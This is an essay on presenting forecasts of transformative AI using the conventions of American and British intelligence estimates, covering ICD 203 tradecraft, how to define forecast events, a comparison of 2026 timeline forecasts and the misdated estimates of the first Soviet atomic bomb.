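# Communicating forecasts of transformative AI with the methods of national intelligence estimates

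## What intelligence estimates are and why they bear on AI timelines

An intelligence estimate is a written judgment by intelligence analysts about something that is unknown or has not yet happened. It is written for leaders who must make decisions before the facts are known, such as how to deal with a rival that may be building a nuclear weapon or a government that may not survive the year. Since the middle of the twentieth century, the American and British services have developed conventions for writing these judgments. The services use fixed words for probability, state separately how well founded a judgment is, and tell the reader when agencies disagree.

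Forecasts of transformative AI pose much the same communication problem. Transformative AI is AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive, but officials have to plan anyway. People who study the question often answer with a timeline forecast, which gives the probability that a defined AI event will have happened by each of several dates. Such forecasts are easy to misread, and intelligence services have long experience presenting uncertain judgments to busy people.

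### Who writes an estimate, and how

The National Intelligence Council produces the most authoritative American intelligence product, the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which is a judgment agreed among the country's intelligence agencies. *Estimating the estimators*, Tom Griffin's August 2026 essay on the Council, describes its National Intelligence Officers as the government's most senior subject and area experts, who condense a mass of agency views and sources into one text.

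An NIE usually begins with a request from a senior policymaker, a military commander or Congress. The responsible officer writes terms of reference, a short paper that sets the questions, the drafting assignments and the schedule. One or more analysts write a draft. Agency representatives then review it together line by line, and an agency that cannot accept a judgment may record its own view. The agency heads approve the final text. The main conclusions, called key judgments, come first and are written so that a reader who stops there still gets the substance.

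The Council also writes shorter assessments, and one on Iran shows the language in use. Griffin recounts that the *Washington Post* revealed the assessment in March 2026. It concluded that even a large-scale American assault would be "unlikely" to oust the country's military and clerical establishment. The administration would not say whether the President had been briefed on it before ordering the attack.

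Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO) writes for the Prime Minister, the National Security Council and senior policymakers. It draws on secret reports, press and think-tank material, and experts inside and outside government. Its drafts usually go to the Joint Intelligence Committee, chaired by the head of the JIO, where senior representatives from across government review and endorse them. The JIO distinguishes analysis, which it compares to fitting together the pieces of a jigsaw, from assessment, which means understanding the whole picture when some pieces are missing. It already covers emerging technology.

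A team inside the JIO, under the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), sets standards for more than 1,700 analysts across the British government. In the published version of those standards, PHIA (2025) says that a judgment should be falsifiable and contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. Many AI forecasts would break this rule. For example, "AI will soon transform the economy" has at best a vague hypothesis and no usable date. "It is unlikely that AI systems will do most of the paid work now done at a computer by the end of 2028" has all three parts, though someone would still have to define "most".

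### From Kent's board to Directive 203

The NIE came out of the failure of the young CIA's analytical office to foresee North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950. President Truman chose General Walter Bedell Smith to overhaul the agency, and that November Smith brought in two historians, William Langer of Harvard and Sherman Kent of Yale, to run a new Office of National Estimates. Its Board of National Estimates was responsible for the NIEs. An interagency committee reviewed the texts and guaranteed a right of dissent. The CIA historian Donald Steury recounts this history in his introduction to Kent (1994), *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, a collection of Kent's essays.

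Kent chaired the board from 1952 to 1967. He wrote, "Estimating is what you do when you do not know." His board tried to convey the full range of possibilities even when it firmly favored one. Its reputation survived a serious mistake. In September 1962, it published an estimate that argued that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put offensive missiles in Cuba, weeks before American reconnaissance flights found them there. Kent later used the error as a lesson for younger analysts.

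The Nixon administration abolished the office in 1973. National Intelligence Officers took over its work, and in 1979 they became the National Intelligence Council, according to a history from the consulting firm SMA. The next large reform, the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, followed the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. It created the post of Director of National Intelligence, with an office (ODNI) to coordinate the agencies. ODNI then began to write common rules for analysis.

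Those rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), first issued in June 2007. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) is the current text and has had only technical amendments since. Its five standards require all analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine "tradecraft standards". Each of the nine applies fairly easily to AI forecasts, though the directive was not written with AI in mind.

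| Tradecraft standard | What ICD 203 asks of analysts | The same rule in a timeline forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods | Say whether a capability figure comes from the developer or from an outside tester |
| Uncertainty | Give the likelihood of the event and the analysts' confidence in the basis for that judgment, and explain the doubts | Give a probability by a date, then say how good the evidence is |
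| Assumptions | Keep evidence, assumptions and judgments apart, and say what follows if an assumption fails | Label continued growth in computing power as an assumption, and show how the dates move without it |
| Alternatives | Assess plausible rival hypotheses, above all where an improbable event would have large effects | Cover a long plateau and a sudden acceleration as well as the central case |
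| Relevance | Address the implications for the reader | Say which decisions depend on the date |
| Argument | Put a clear main message first and acknowledge contrary information | Open with the dated judgment |
| Change | Say how the judgment differs from earlier ones, and why | Print the old forecast beside the new one |
| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgment the evidence allows | Commit to a probability even where experts are far apart |
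| Visuals | Use graphics where they convey the point better than prose | Plot the probability of arrival against the year |

The uncertainty standard is the most detailed. It provides a scale of probability words and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The accuracy standard may matter more for AI. In it, ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". An adviser who says only that nobody can know when transformative AI will come avoids being wrong but gives the reader nothing to plan with.

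ICD 203 is an executive directive, so a Director can rewrite it. Section 603 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill now before the Senate, would make that harder by putting the standards into statute. The bill, which the committee reported in May, would also require most products of 300 words or more to include a section explaining their tradecraft, and require the agencies to develop metrics for how well they comply with the standards. But the bill refers back to ICD 203 for the probability words, which seems to leave the Director free to change them.

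### Some terms for reading a timeline forecast

"Transformative AI" is AI with an effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution, such as a system that could run most of the world's laboratories and offices at a fraction of today's cost. No one could name the day on which such an effect had occurred, so an estimate has to replace the term with a testable event.

Suppose someone has done that and gives this hypothetical forecast: a 10% chance that the event happens by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2028, 45% by the end of 2029 and 55% by the end of 2030. The remaining 45% is spread thinly over later years and the possibility that the event never happens.

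The median is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. Here it falls in 2030, because the total is 45% at the start of that year and 55% at the end. The mode is the single most probable year. Subtracting each total from the next gives 20% for 2028, 15% for 2029 and 10% for 2030, so the mode is 2028. One newspaper could report that the forecaster expects the event in 2028 and another that the forecaster expects it in 2030, and both would have a basis, even though the forecaster gives 2028 only a 20% chance.

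Calibration and discrimination are two further measures of how good a forecaster is. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated analyst gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. An analyst discriminates well if, for example, they give an 80% chance to most of the coups that happen and a 10% chance to most of those that do not.

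A forecaster can have good calibration without good discrimination. If thirty of a hundred possible events will occur, an analyst who answers "30%" every time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because nobody can tell from the answers which thirty to prepare for. Neither quality can be judged from a single event, such as the arrival of transformative AI. A reader deciding whether to trust a forecaster's 2030 median therefore has to look at that forecaster's record on many smaller questions with earlier deadlines.

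### Why the match is timely

On October 4, 2026, President Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new federal task force on AI called the "Super Intelligence Force", after the President's preferred name for the technology. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, Trump wrote that many consider AI "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", which is close to the definition of transformative AI. The task force reports to the President and the White House chief of staff. Clayton had been in office for two months. ODNI's *Leadership* page describes the Director as the President's principal adviser on intelligence.

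The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to an AFP story that cites the *Wall Street Journal* for the figure (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) dates the start of that period to October 15, when the members met and adopted a charter, so it would end on February 12, 2027. At the same meeting, the members agreed to commission a study from the President's science advisers on three areas of risk. The first is the security of computer networks and essential services, the second is biological threats and technology with both civilian and military uses, and the third is "model control and accountability".

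The answers to those three questions depend on when transformative AI arrives, though none of the questions is about timing. Safeguards that take three years to build are adequate on some timelines and useless on others. The task force has so far focused on nearer-term work. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, and that one of the vice chairs is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches and other incidents. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, describes an effort to make companies behave responsibly under existing law. According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), the chairs and company leaders agreed in early December on deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord,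 including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

The official whose office maintains the rules for estimates now also leads on AI policy. That makes it easier to apply those rules to AI, but also harder to keep to them. Kent wanted analysts to set out alternative courses "without indicating choice" (quoted in Griffin), and ICD 203 forbids them to shape a judgment around a preferred policy. The Director chairs the task force and has policies to defend, so if the Council ever wrote an estimate of AI timelines, its superior would have a stake in the answer.

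It would also be writing without the Strategic Futures Group, the unit of the National Intelligence Council that used to look furthest ahead. The group wrote *Global Trends*, a report on the world fifteen to twenty years out that the intelligence community produced every four or five years from 1997. The last edition came out in March 2021. *Global Trends* states that it gives the Council's own perspective and not the coordinated view of the agencies, so it was not an estimate in the strict sense, but it covered the time horizon that many AI forecasts need.

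In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director, closed the group and dropped the edition it had drafted for that year. The government gave political bias as its reason. In a fact sheet, ODNI accused the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda. ODNI added that Gabbard's team had found that the draft violated "professional analytic tradecraft standards" to promote an agenda contrary to the President's national security priorities.

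Critics reject this account. In The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, the former intelligence officer Paul Pillar calls the accusations nonsensical. He argues that few intelligence products are further removed from current policy debates, since the reports look decades ahead and identify problems without proposing solutions. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the series had ever had a political agenda. It also reports that former officials suggested the series' treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the Trump administration's message on fossil fuels.

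The fact sheet does not identify the standards the draft broke or cite an offending passage, so outsiders cannot check the charge. The form of the charge is still troubling, because conflict with a President's priorities is not an analytic fault under ICD 203, which protects that kind of independence. A long-range AI estimate would be open to the same complaint, because any date it gave would help one side of the argument about regulation.

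The Council has survived but is weaker. ODNI moved it to headquarters and gave it work from other units that Gabbard had cut back. In June 2026 the official responsible for it left, and Griffin cites a report that several of its senior staff also left.

### Where the analogy is weak

Estimates usually concern foreign governments and armed groups. But many of the companies that will decide how fast AI advances are American, and American law restricts what intelligence agencies may collect about people and firms at home. A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive needs estimates of progress at both Chinese and Californian laboratories, but only the Chinese ones are ordinary subjects for intelligence work.

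Secret evidence also plays a different part in AI forecasting. Much Cold War estimating dealt with what SMA calls strategic puzzles, questions with answers that the Soviet Union kept secret, such as the number of missiles in a silo field. The arrival date of transformative AI is not a puzzle of this kind, because no one knows it. The lack of secret evidence may matter little over long horizons. The former Council chairman Gregory Treverton (2021) writes in *Global Trends* that hardly any secret information helps much when looking out "more than a year or so". Secrets do matter in AI over shorter periods, but companies hold them, in the form of unreleased models and internal measurements. Those companies have a financial interest in what the public believes. Analysts are used to sources with motives, and the directive's rule on describing sources applies here with little change.

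The lack of precedent is a harder problem. An analyst estimating the chance of a coup can count past coups, but there are no past arrivals of transformative AI to count, and the industrial revolution, the nearest comparison, took generations. The estimating system is also weaker at handling sharp breaks. Steury, introducing Kent, judges that the system Kent built suited long-term studies of Soviet forces better than sudden shifts in the Soviet leadership. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft argues more broadly that coordination among agencies weeds out basic errors but is a poor way to anticipate discontinuities. The article's examples are uneven, since the misjudgment of Iraq's weapons was a failure of intelligence analysis, while the hope that trade would liberalize China was as much a belief of politicians and economists. The worry still applies to AI, because a text that every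 participant can accept may drift toward the middle of the range and leave out the early dates that would matter most.

Another difference is that American intelligence estimates by custom describe what others will do and leave American policy to policymakers. That separation is difficult to maintain for AI, because American export controls on chips, safety rules and public spending all affect when transformative AI arrives. Leaving these policies out makes a forecast incomplete, but including them requires analysts to predict what their own readers will do. The directive's rule on assumptions partly solves this problem, because analysts can state which policies they assume and how the probabilities would change under different ones.

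## Defining the event and the deadline

"When will transformative AI arrive?" fails PHIA's requirement that a judgment be falsifiable. To fix the question, an estimator has to specify the event, the test that would show it has happened, who applies the test, the deadline, and the conditions the forecast assumes.

### Building a question that someone can judge

People who talk about AI timelines often have different events in mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six. They range from the development of a system with particular capabilities, to the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, to everyone's death. A single forecaster could reasonably date these events years apart.

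Once the event is chosen, forecasters need a test for whether it has happened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), gives a fairly complete one. The event is the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defines as an AI system on the market that meets two criteria. It must outperform the 90th-percentile human professional, at 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

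Nobody could carry out that test in full, since it covers every kind of office work. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked its panelists for the year in which more than half of them would agree that such a system exists. This question can be answered, but it asks panelists to predict each other's opinions. If they were slow to agree, the date would be later than the system's actual arrival. The design is also easy to misreport, and the institute corrected an earlier report on the same panel after readers objected to how it had presented answers to a question of this kind. In a 2022 tournament with 169 forecasters, which Hadshar describes, the institute instead counted AGI as existing once the philosopher Nick Bostrom said it did. Using one judge gives a clear answer, but that answer depends on the judge's health and temperament.

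Companies are tempting judges of whether an event has occurred because often only they have the evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when it observes capabilities advancing, or expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when the cause is plausibly AI's own work rather than, for example, more computing power. In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at the testing organization METR, concluded from her colleagues' findings that Anthropic had already crossed it.

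Those findings are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had extensive access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot settle the matter. An estimate that relies on such a threshold should name an outside judge in advance and secure that judge's access to the data.

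The deadline also needs care, because an event inside a company may stay secret for months. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a forecast had set a deadline of September 30 for that event, the answer would depend on whether the models had to cross the threshold by then or the public had to know by then that they had.

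The last part is the set of conditions on which the forecast depends. Many AI forecasters assume that nobody deliberately slows development down. If someone does, their forecast is neither right nor wrong, and readers who missed the condition will misjudge it.

A question with all five parts might read as follows. *By December 31, 2030, will there be an AI system on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in each of twenty occupations listed in an annex, at no more than five times the cost of human labor? Five examiners, appointed before the forecast, will test the leading systems and rule by March 31, 2031. The forecast assumes that no government or group of companies halts the training of frontier models for more than six months.* The twenty occupations are a compromise between covering all non-physical work and choosing a set that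 the examiners can test.

### What the current forecasts are about

Four forecasts from 2026 give dates between 2027 and 2050, each for a different event. The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts two events, a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

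Sentinel, a forecasting group that publishes a regular bulletin on global risks, asked its members about artificial superintelligence. Five forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, so the middle date was 2031.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners and experts by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of the respondents, 87% had served in the US government.

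| Forecast | When made | Exact event | Conditions | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, SAR | November 2026 | A company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, TED-AI | November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
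| Sentinel | 2026 | An AI system is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | No slowdown by governments or the industry; no catastrophe | Median 2031 |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, "AGI-like" | April 30 to July 15, 2026 | AI has human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | None in the definition | Median 2032 |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, "ASI-like" | April 30 to July 15, 2026 | AI significantly surpasses human knowledge and intelligence in all domains | None in the definition | Median 2038 |
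| Forecasting Research Institute | April 20 to May 11, 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI on the market outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | The event happens before 2100 | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

The security survey is the easiest to misquote. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 63% expect AGI-like systems by 2032 and 80% by 2035. Those figures are shares of respondents whose best guess fell by that year, not probabilities, so a headline that gave AGI an 80% chance by 2035 would be wrong. Twenty respondents said the step from AGI to superintelligence would never happen. The definition also has no threshold, so one respondent could take "human-level" to mean a good staff officer and another a Nobel laureate.

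The survey's comparison with other forecasts has the same weakness. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their dates are close to those of professional forecasters, citing the AI Futures Project's model and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the first "weakly general" AI system. Both sources concern different events from the survey's, so the similar dates are not much evidence of agreement.

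In a footnote to its results, the Forecasting Research Institute mistakenly describes the AGI event as a commercial system outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a much higher threshold than the 90th percentile in the main text. An official who copied the footnote into a briefing would attach the panel's dates to an event the panel did not forecast.

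### A survey in which the wording moved the date by 69 years

An older survey showed how much wording alone can matter. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results. AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups were to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continued without major disruption.

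The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The surveyors assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. However, the occupation question asked about several individual jobs before it asked about all of them, which may have brought hard cases to mind.

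The survey date also mattered. A year earlier, AI Impacts had asked a similar group the same questions and got 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. The task date moved 13 years closer in one year.

The choice of respondents also affected the forecast date. Epoch AI reports on 421 people who entered a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025, most of whom had heard of it through social media or an AI newsletter. They answered a question with the same "every task" definition. Half of them expected the event by 2030, 17 years before the researchers' date, and 90% expected it by 2040. They were volunteers with a strong interest in AI, and many were early in their careers, so their answers do not show what the field as a whole believed.

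### Where the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from

The AI Futures Project expects its SAR in 2027, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI in 2050. Part of this 23-year gap is not disagreement, though a newspaper could present it all that way. A rough calculation can show how large that part is.

The difference in events probably explains about two years of the gap between the forecasts. In the forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, TED-AI is the closest match to the institute's AGI. They give it a 35–65% chance before 2028, which puts their median dates in 2027 or probably not long after. TED-AI requires more skill, but the institute also requires that the system be on sale and affordable, and that a majority of panelists agree. Meeting those extra requirements should take no more than a year or two if progress is as fast as the AI Futures Project expects.

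Sentinel's forecast supports a low figure. Its event is at least as demanding as any other in the table, yet its median date is 2031, 19 years before the institute's median for an easier event. If the difficulty of the event determined the dates, Sentinel's would be the later of the two.

The date of polling accounts for perhaps three to five years. Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest influence on their update. They infer from METR's figures that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. The institute's panel answered six months before that assessment came out. In August, the most bullish author at the AI Futures Project gave an SAR a 50% chance before 2029, and that author's date moved at least a year earlier over the next three months. The allowance for the panel is larger because its dates were much further off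 and twice as much time has passed, but nobody knows how far the panel would move its dates if it were polled again.

The conditions can move a forecast earlier or later. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 55% chance by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2028 if nobody slows AI down, but also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule the event out in both years. The overall chances are then 0.7 × 55%, or about 39%, by the end of 2027 and 0.7 × 75%, or about 53%, by the end of 2028, which moves the median from 2027 to 2028. A likelier or longer slowdown would move it further, so one to three years is a reasonable allowance. The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists take government action seriously. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI system by 2030.

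The institute's median date of 2050 assumes that the event happens before 2100, which makes the date look too early. Its experts put the chance of that at 80%, so the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%. They put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall median is about halfway between, around 2057. This is approximate, because the institute reports medians of separate answers, but it widens the gap from 23 years to about 30.

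Differences in events, polling dates and the slowdown condition together explain some six to ten of the original 23 years. The remaining 13 to 17 years are real disagreement, or 20 or more if one starts from 2057. A spread of that size is believable because it appears even when the wording is constant. Sentinel's five forecasters answered the same question under the same conditions, and their medians ranged from 2030 to 2050.

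Much of the disagreement is about how far apart the events are. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% success, by 2030. The same panel put AGI twenty years after that. The AI Futures Project thinks that once AI can do AI research, it will speed up its own improvement and the remaining abilities will follow quickly. If the panel is right, forecasts of when AI can do AI research and when it can do all office work could differ by many years without contradicting each other. The two years allowed above for the difference in events would then be far too few.

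The recent record favors the faster view, at least over short periods. The institute's panel expected the best AI system at the end of 2026 to manage software tasks of three to four hours with 80% success. METR measured a model at three hours and six minutes on May 8, before polling had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. These results are a good reason to treat 2050 as late, but they are weaker evidence for 2027, because faster progress in software does not show how long the step from software to all other office work will take.

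People who have read the same recent evidence can make forecasts that differ only slightly. Writing about the same event a week after the AI Futures Project's update, Mowshowitz put the probability of an SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". A reader who compared only the words "likely" and "unlikely" would see a dispute, though the probabilities may be fairly close.

### Three candidate events

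An office that has to choose one event for an estimate of transformative AI has three obvious candidates: AI replacing the best AI researchers, AI outperforming professionals in all non-physical work, and a measured jump in economic growth.

Economic growth is the easiest to test. The event could be that American output, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 10% in one calendar year, which has not happened since the Second World War. Anyone could check the official figure, but statisticians revise it, so the question would have to name the release that counts. It would also have to exclude a jump caused by recovery from a deep recession. The main problem is that the figure would come late. It is published after the year ends, and AI may have been changing the world for some time before it spread widely enough to affect national output. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten,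 Scott Alexander expects AI to exceed the best human minds before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. If so, a government that waited for the growth figures would get no warning of superintelligence.

The replacement of AI researchers would probably come first, and the other changes could follow quickly, so it is the most useful event for officials responsible for security. But it depends on what a company would prefer, and no company will fire its whole research staff to test that. The AI Futures Project has faced the same difficulty with a related event, the Automated Coder, which arrives when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that they had tied this event to METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks that AI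 can complete. They could not tell what length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite length would.

Measuring the pace of progress gives a better test. An estimate could forecast whether an outside assessor with full access will find that AI has tripled the speed of research at a leading company. Officials should not count on other signs to alert them. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked security practitioners whether reliable warnings would precede an AGI-like system, 39% were confident and 39% were skeptical.

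AI that outperforms professionals in all non-physical work falls between the two. Examiners could test it on a sample of occupations, and it suits a labor or finance ministry because it bears directly on employment, taxation and education. It is less useful for security because a company could use such a system internally for months before selling it, and under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition the event would not occur until the system went on sale. The definition also covers every non-physical occupation, so if AI outperformed professionals in all but one, the event would still not have occurred, even though most office workers would have noticed a change.

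An estimate for security readers should lead with the pace of AI research. Economic growth figures are more useful afterwards, for checking whether the expected effects appeared.

### Estimating several events together

The example of the single missing occupation raises the serious objection that a precisely defined event may miss what matters. AI could upset the military balance or escape human control without passing a test of office work, and a forecaster can be exactly right about a threshold that is unimportant. Some of the security practitioners went further, and one told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that AGI and superintelligence are not "useful constructs to inform policy".

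Going back to vague wording does not help, because readers then supply their own definitions. When a reader suggested that Sentinel define superintelligence more concretely, one of its forecasters answered that a periodical did not need to worry much about the exact definition. The reader replied that their median forecast could be anywhere from a few years to a few centuries away, depending on the definition.

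It is better to forecast several linked events, so that no single event has to define "transformative". An office might choose a tripling of the pace of AI research, AI that beats professionals in all non-physical work, and 10% economic growth, along with an event that concerns danger directly, such as an AI system operating outside its developer's control for a month.

Linking the events also exposes contradictions. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would almost certainly beat them at AI research, so the chance of TED-AI by a given date cannot be higher than the chance of an SAR by then. Anyone who gives TED-AI a 65% chance before 2028 has to give an SAR at least 65%. The respondents to AI Impacts did not have to make their forecasts consistent in this way, because each saw only one of the two questions.

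The links are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. Suppose analysts give an SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and TED-AI a 70% chance of arriving by the same date if the SAR has arrived. The chance of TED-AI by then is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. If new evidence raises the chance of the SAR to 80%, the chance of TED-AI rises to 56%, unless the analysts also revise the link. With separate estimates, a reader can see whether two forecasters disagree about how likely the SAR is or about how likely TED-AI is once the SAR has arrived.

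Forecasters can also state the link between two events as a length of time. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander forecasts the gap between AI able to handle 90% of knowledge jobs and AI that clearly surpasses the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 25% chance that it will last less than one year, 50% for less than four and 75% for less than ten. A policymaker can use these numbers to estimate how long there might be to act after the first event, which is not possible with a single arrival date.

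Conditional forecasts also show which decisions depend on the speed of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's work on major risks, the median expert attributed about 67% of the world's total catastrophic risk to AI if capabilities progress rapidly, and about 30% if they progress slowly. METR (2025) and the institute used conditional forecasts to study the step that forecasters disagree about most. They asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate, and what would happen to society, under several hypothetical conditions. This pilot was too small to settle the matter, but conditional questions were the right kind to ask.

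Each linked event still needs its own test and judge. The security survey asked for the chance that AI would operate "outside human control" within ten years. The median answer was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, with clusters at both ends. Some of that spread surely reflects disagreement about the danger. Some may also reflect different interpretations of the question, if some respondents imagined a rogue program on a few servers and others imagined the end of human government. Without a sharper definition, nobody can separate disagreement about the danger from differences in interpretation.

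## Turning a forecast into dated statements

After defining the event and the test for it, an estimator still has to say when the event will come. A forecaster spreads probability over many years, so although most readers would like a single date, several quite different dates can summarize the same forecast.

The *earliest plausible date* is the date before which the forecaster thinks the event too improbable to plan for. It has no definite meaning until someone attaches a probability to it, for example "the date by which the chance reaches 5%". The *mode* is the most likely year, the *median* is the 50% date, and the *mean* is the average of all the possible dates, weighted by their probabilities. A small chance of a very late arrival can make the mean years later. For a *probability by a deadline*, someone picks a date that matters, such as the end of a budget period, and the forecaster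 gives the chance that the event will have happened by then.

The probability distribution for a new technology's arrival date is seldom symmetrical, because the technology cannot arrive in the past but could come decades later than expected. The mode is then usually the earliest date, followed by the median and then the mean. All three would be the same date if the distribution were symmetrical with a single peak.

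### Two dates for the Soviet atomic bomb

American analysts had to put dates on a new technology in the late 1940s, when they tried to predict the first Soviet atomic bomb. In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (July 1948), CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told President Truman that mid-1950 was the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and that mid-1953 was the most probable date.

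*Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949), dated July 1, returned to the question a year later. It was the work of the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee, which included the armed services, the State Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA. According to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified papers, the committee kept both dates but added that the bomb could not come before mid-1951 if the Soviets were using only one particular method of making the fuel.

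The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, ten months before the earliest date and nearly four years before the most probable one. On September 20, three days before Truman announced the test, CIA analysts repeated both dates in a memorandum (published in CIA, 1994).

Neither date had a probability attached, so a planner could not tell from them how likely a Soviet bomb was by, say, the end of 1951. One committee member could have put that chance at 5% and another at 35%, and both could have signed the same text. "Most probable date" was also ambiguous. If it meant the mode, the bomb could still have been more likely than not to come after that date. The "earliest possible" date ruled out the month in which the bomb actually came.

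It is also unclear how much caution the dates contained. In a cover note to the July estimate, the State Department official R. Gordon Arneson explained that military planners used these papers and put "a premium on being safe", which meant assuming that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. He may have meant that the planners made this assumption themselves or that the analysts had already built it into the dates. A planner who did not know whether the dates already included it might have allowed for fast Soviet progress twice or not at all.

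Having two dates also made the error hard to measure. According to Burr, Hillenkoetter told a closed hearing of Congress's atomic energy committee on October 17 that the mistake was "a few months". The chairman then read out the mid-1953 date, and another senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Eight days later, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949) compared the test with the July estimate and mentioned only mid-1950. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, still gives the error as a range, "one-to-four years".

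### How the analysts read the evidence

In its first estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, in October 1946, the CIA gave a range of 1950 to 1953 and warned that this was at best educated guesswork. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) traces how the analysts then put more and more weight on 1953, so that their projections became more precise and less accurate. The analysts relied on the American timetable and the supply of uranium.

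Analysts derived the early date from the American timetable. In June 1947, they judged that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942. They assumed "in the worst case" that the Soviets would go on at the American pace, and called January 1950 the "absolute lower limit" for a bomb. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to their first test in July 1945, and January 1950 is 31 months after June 1947.

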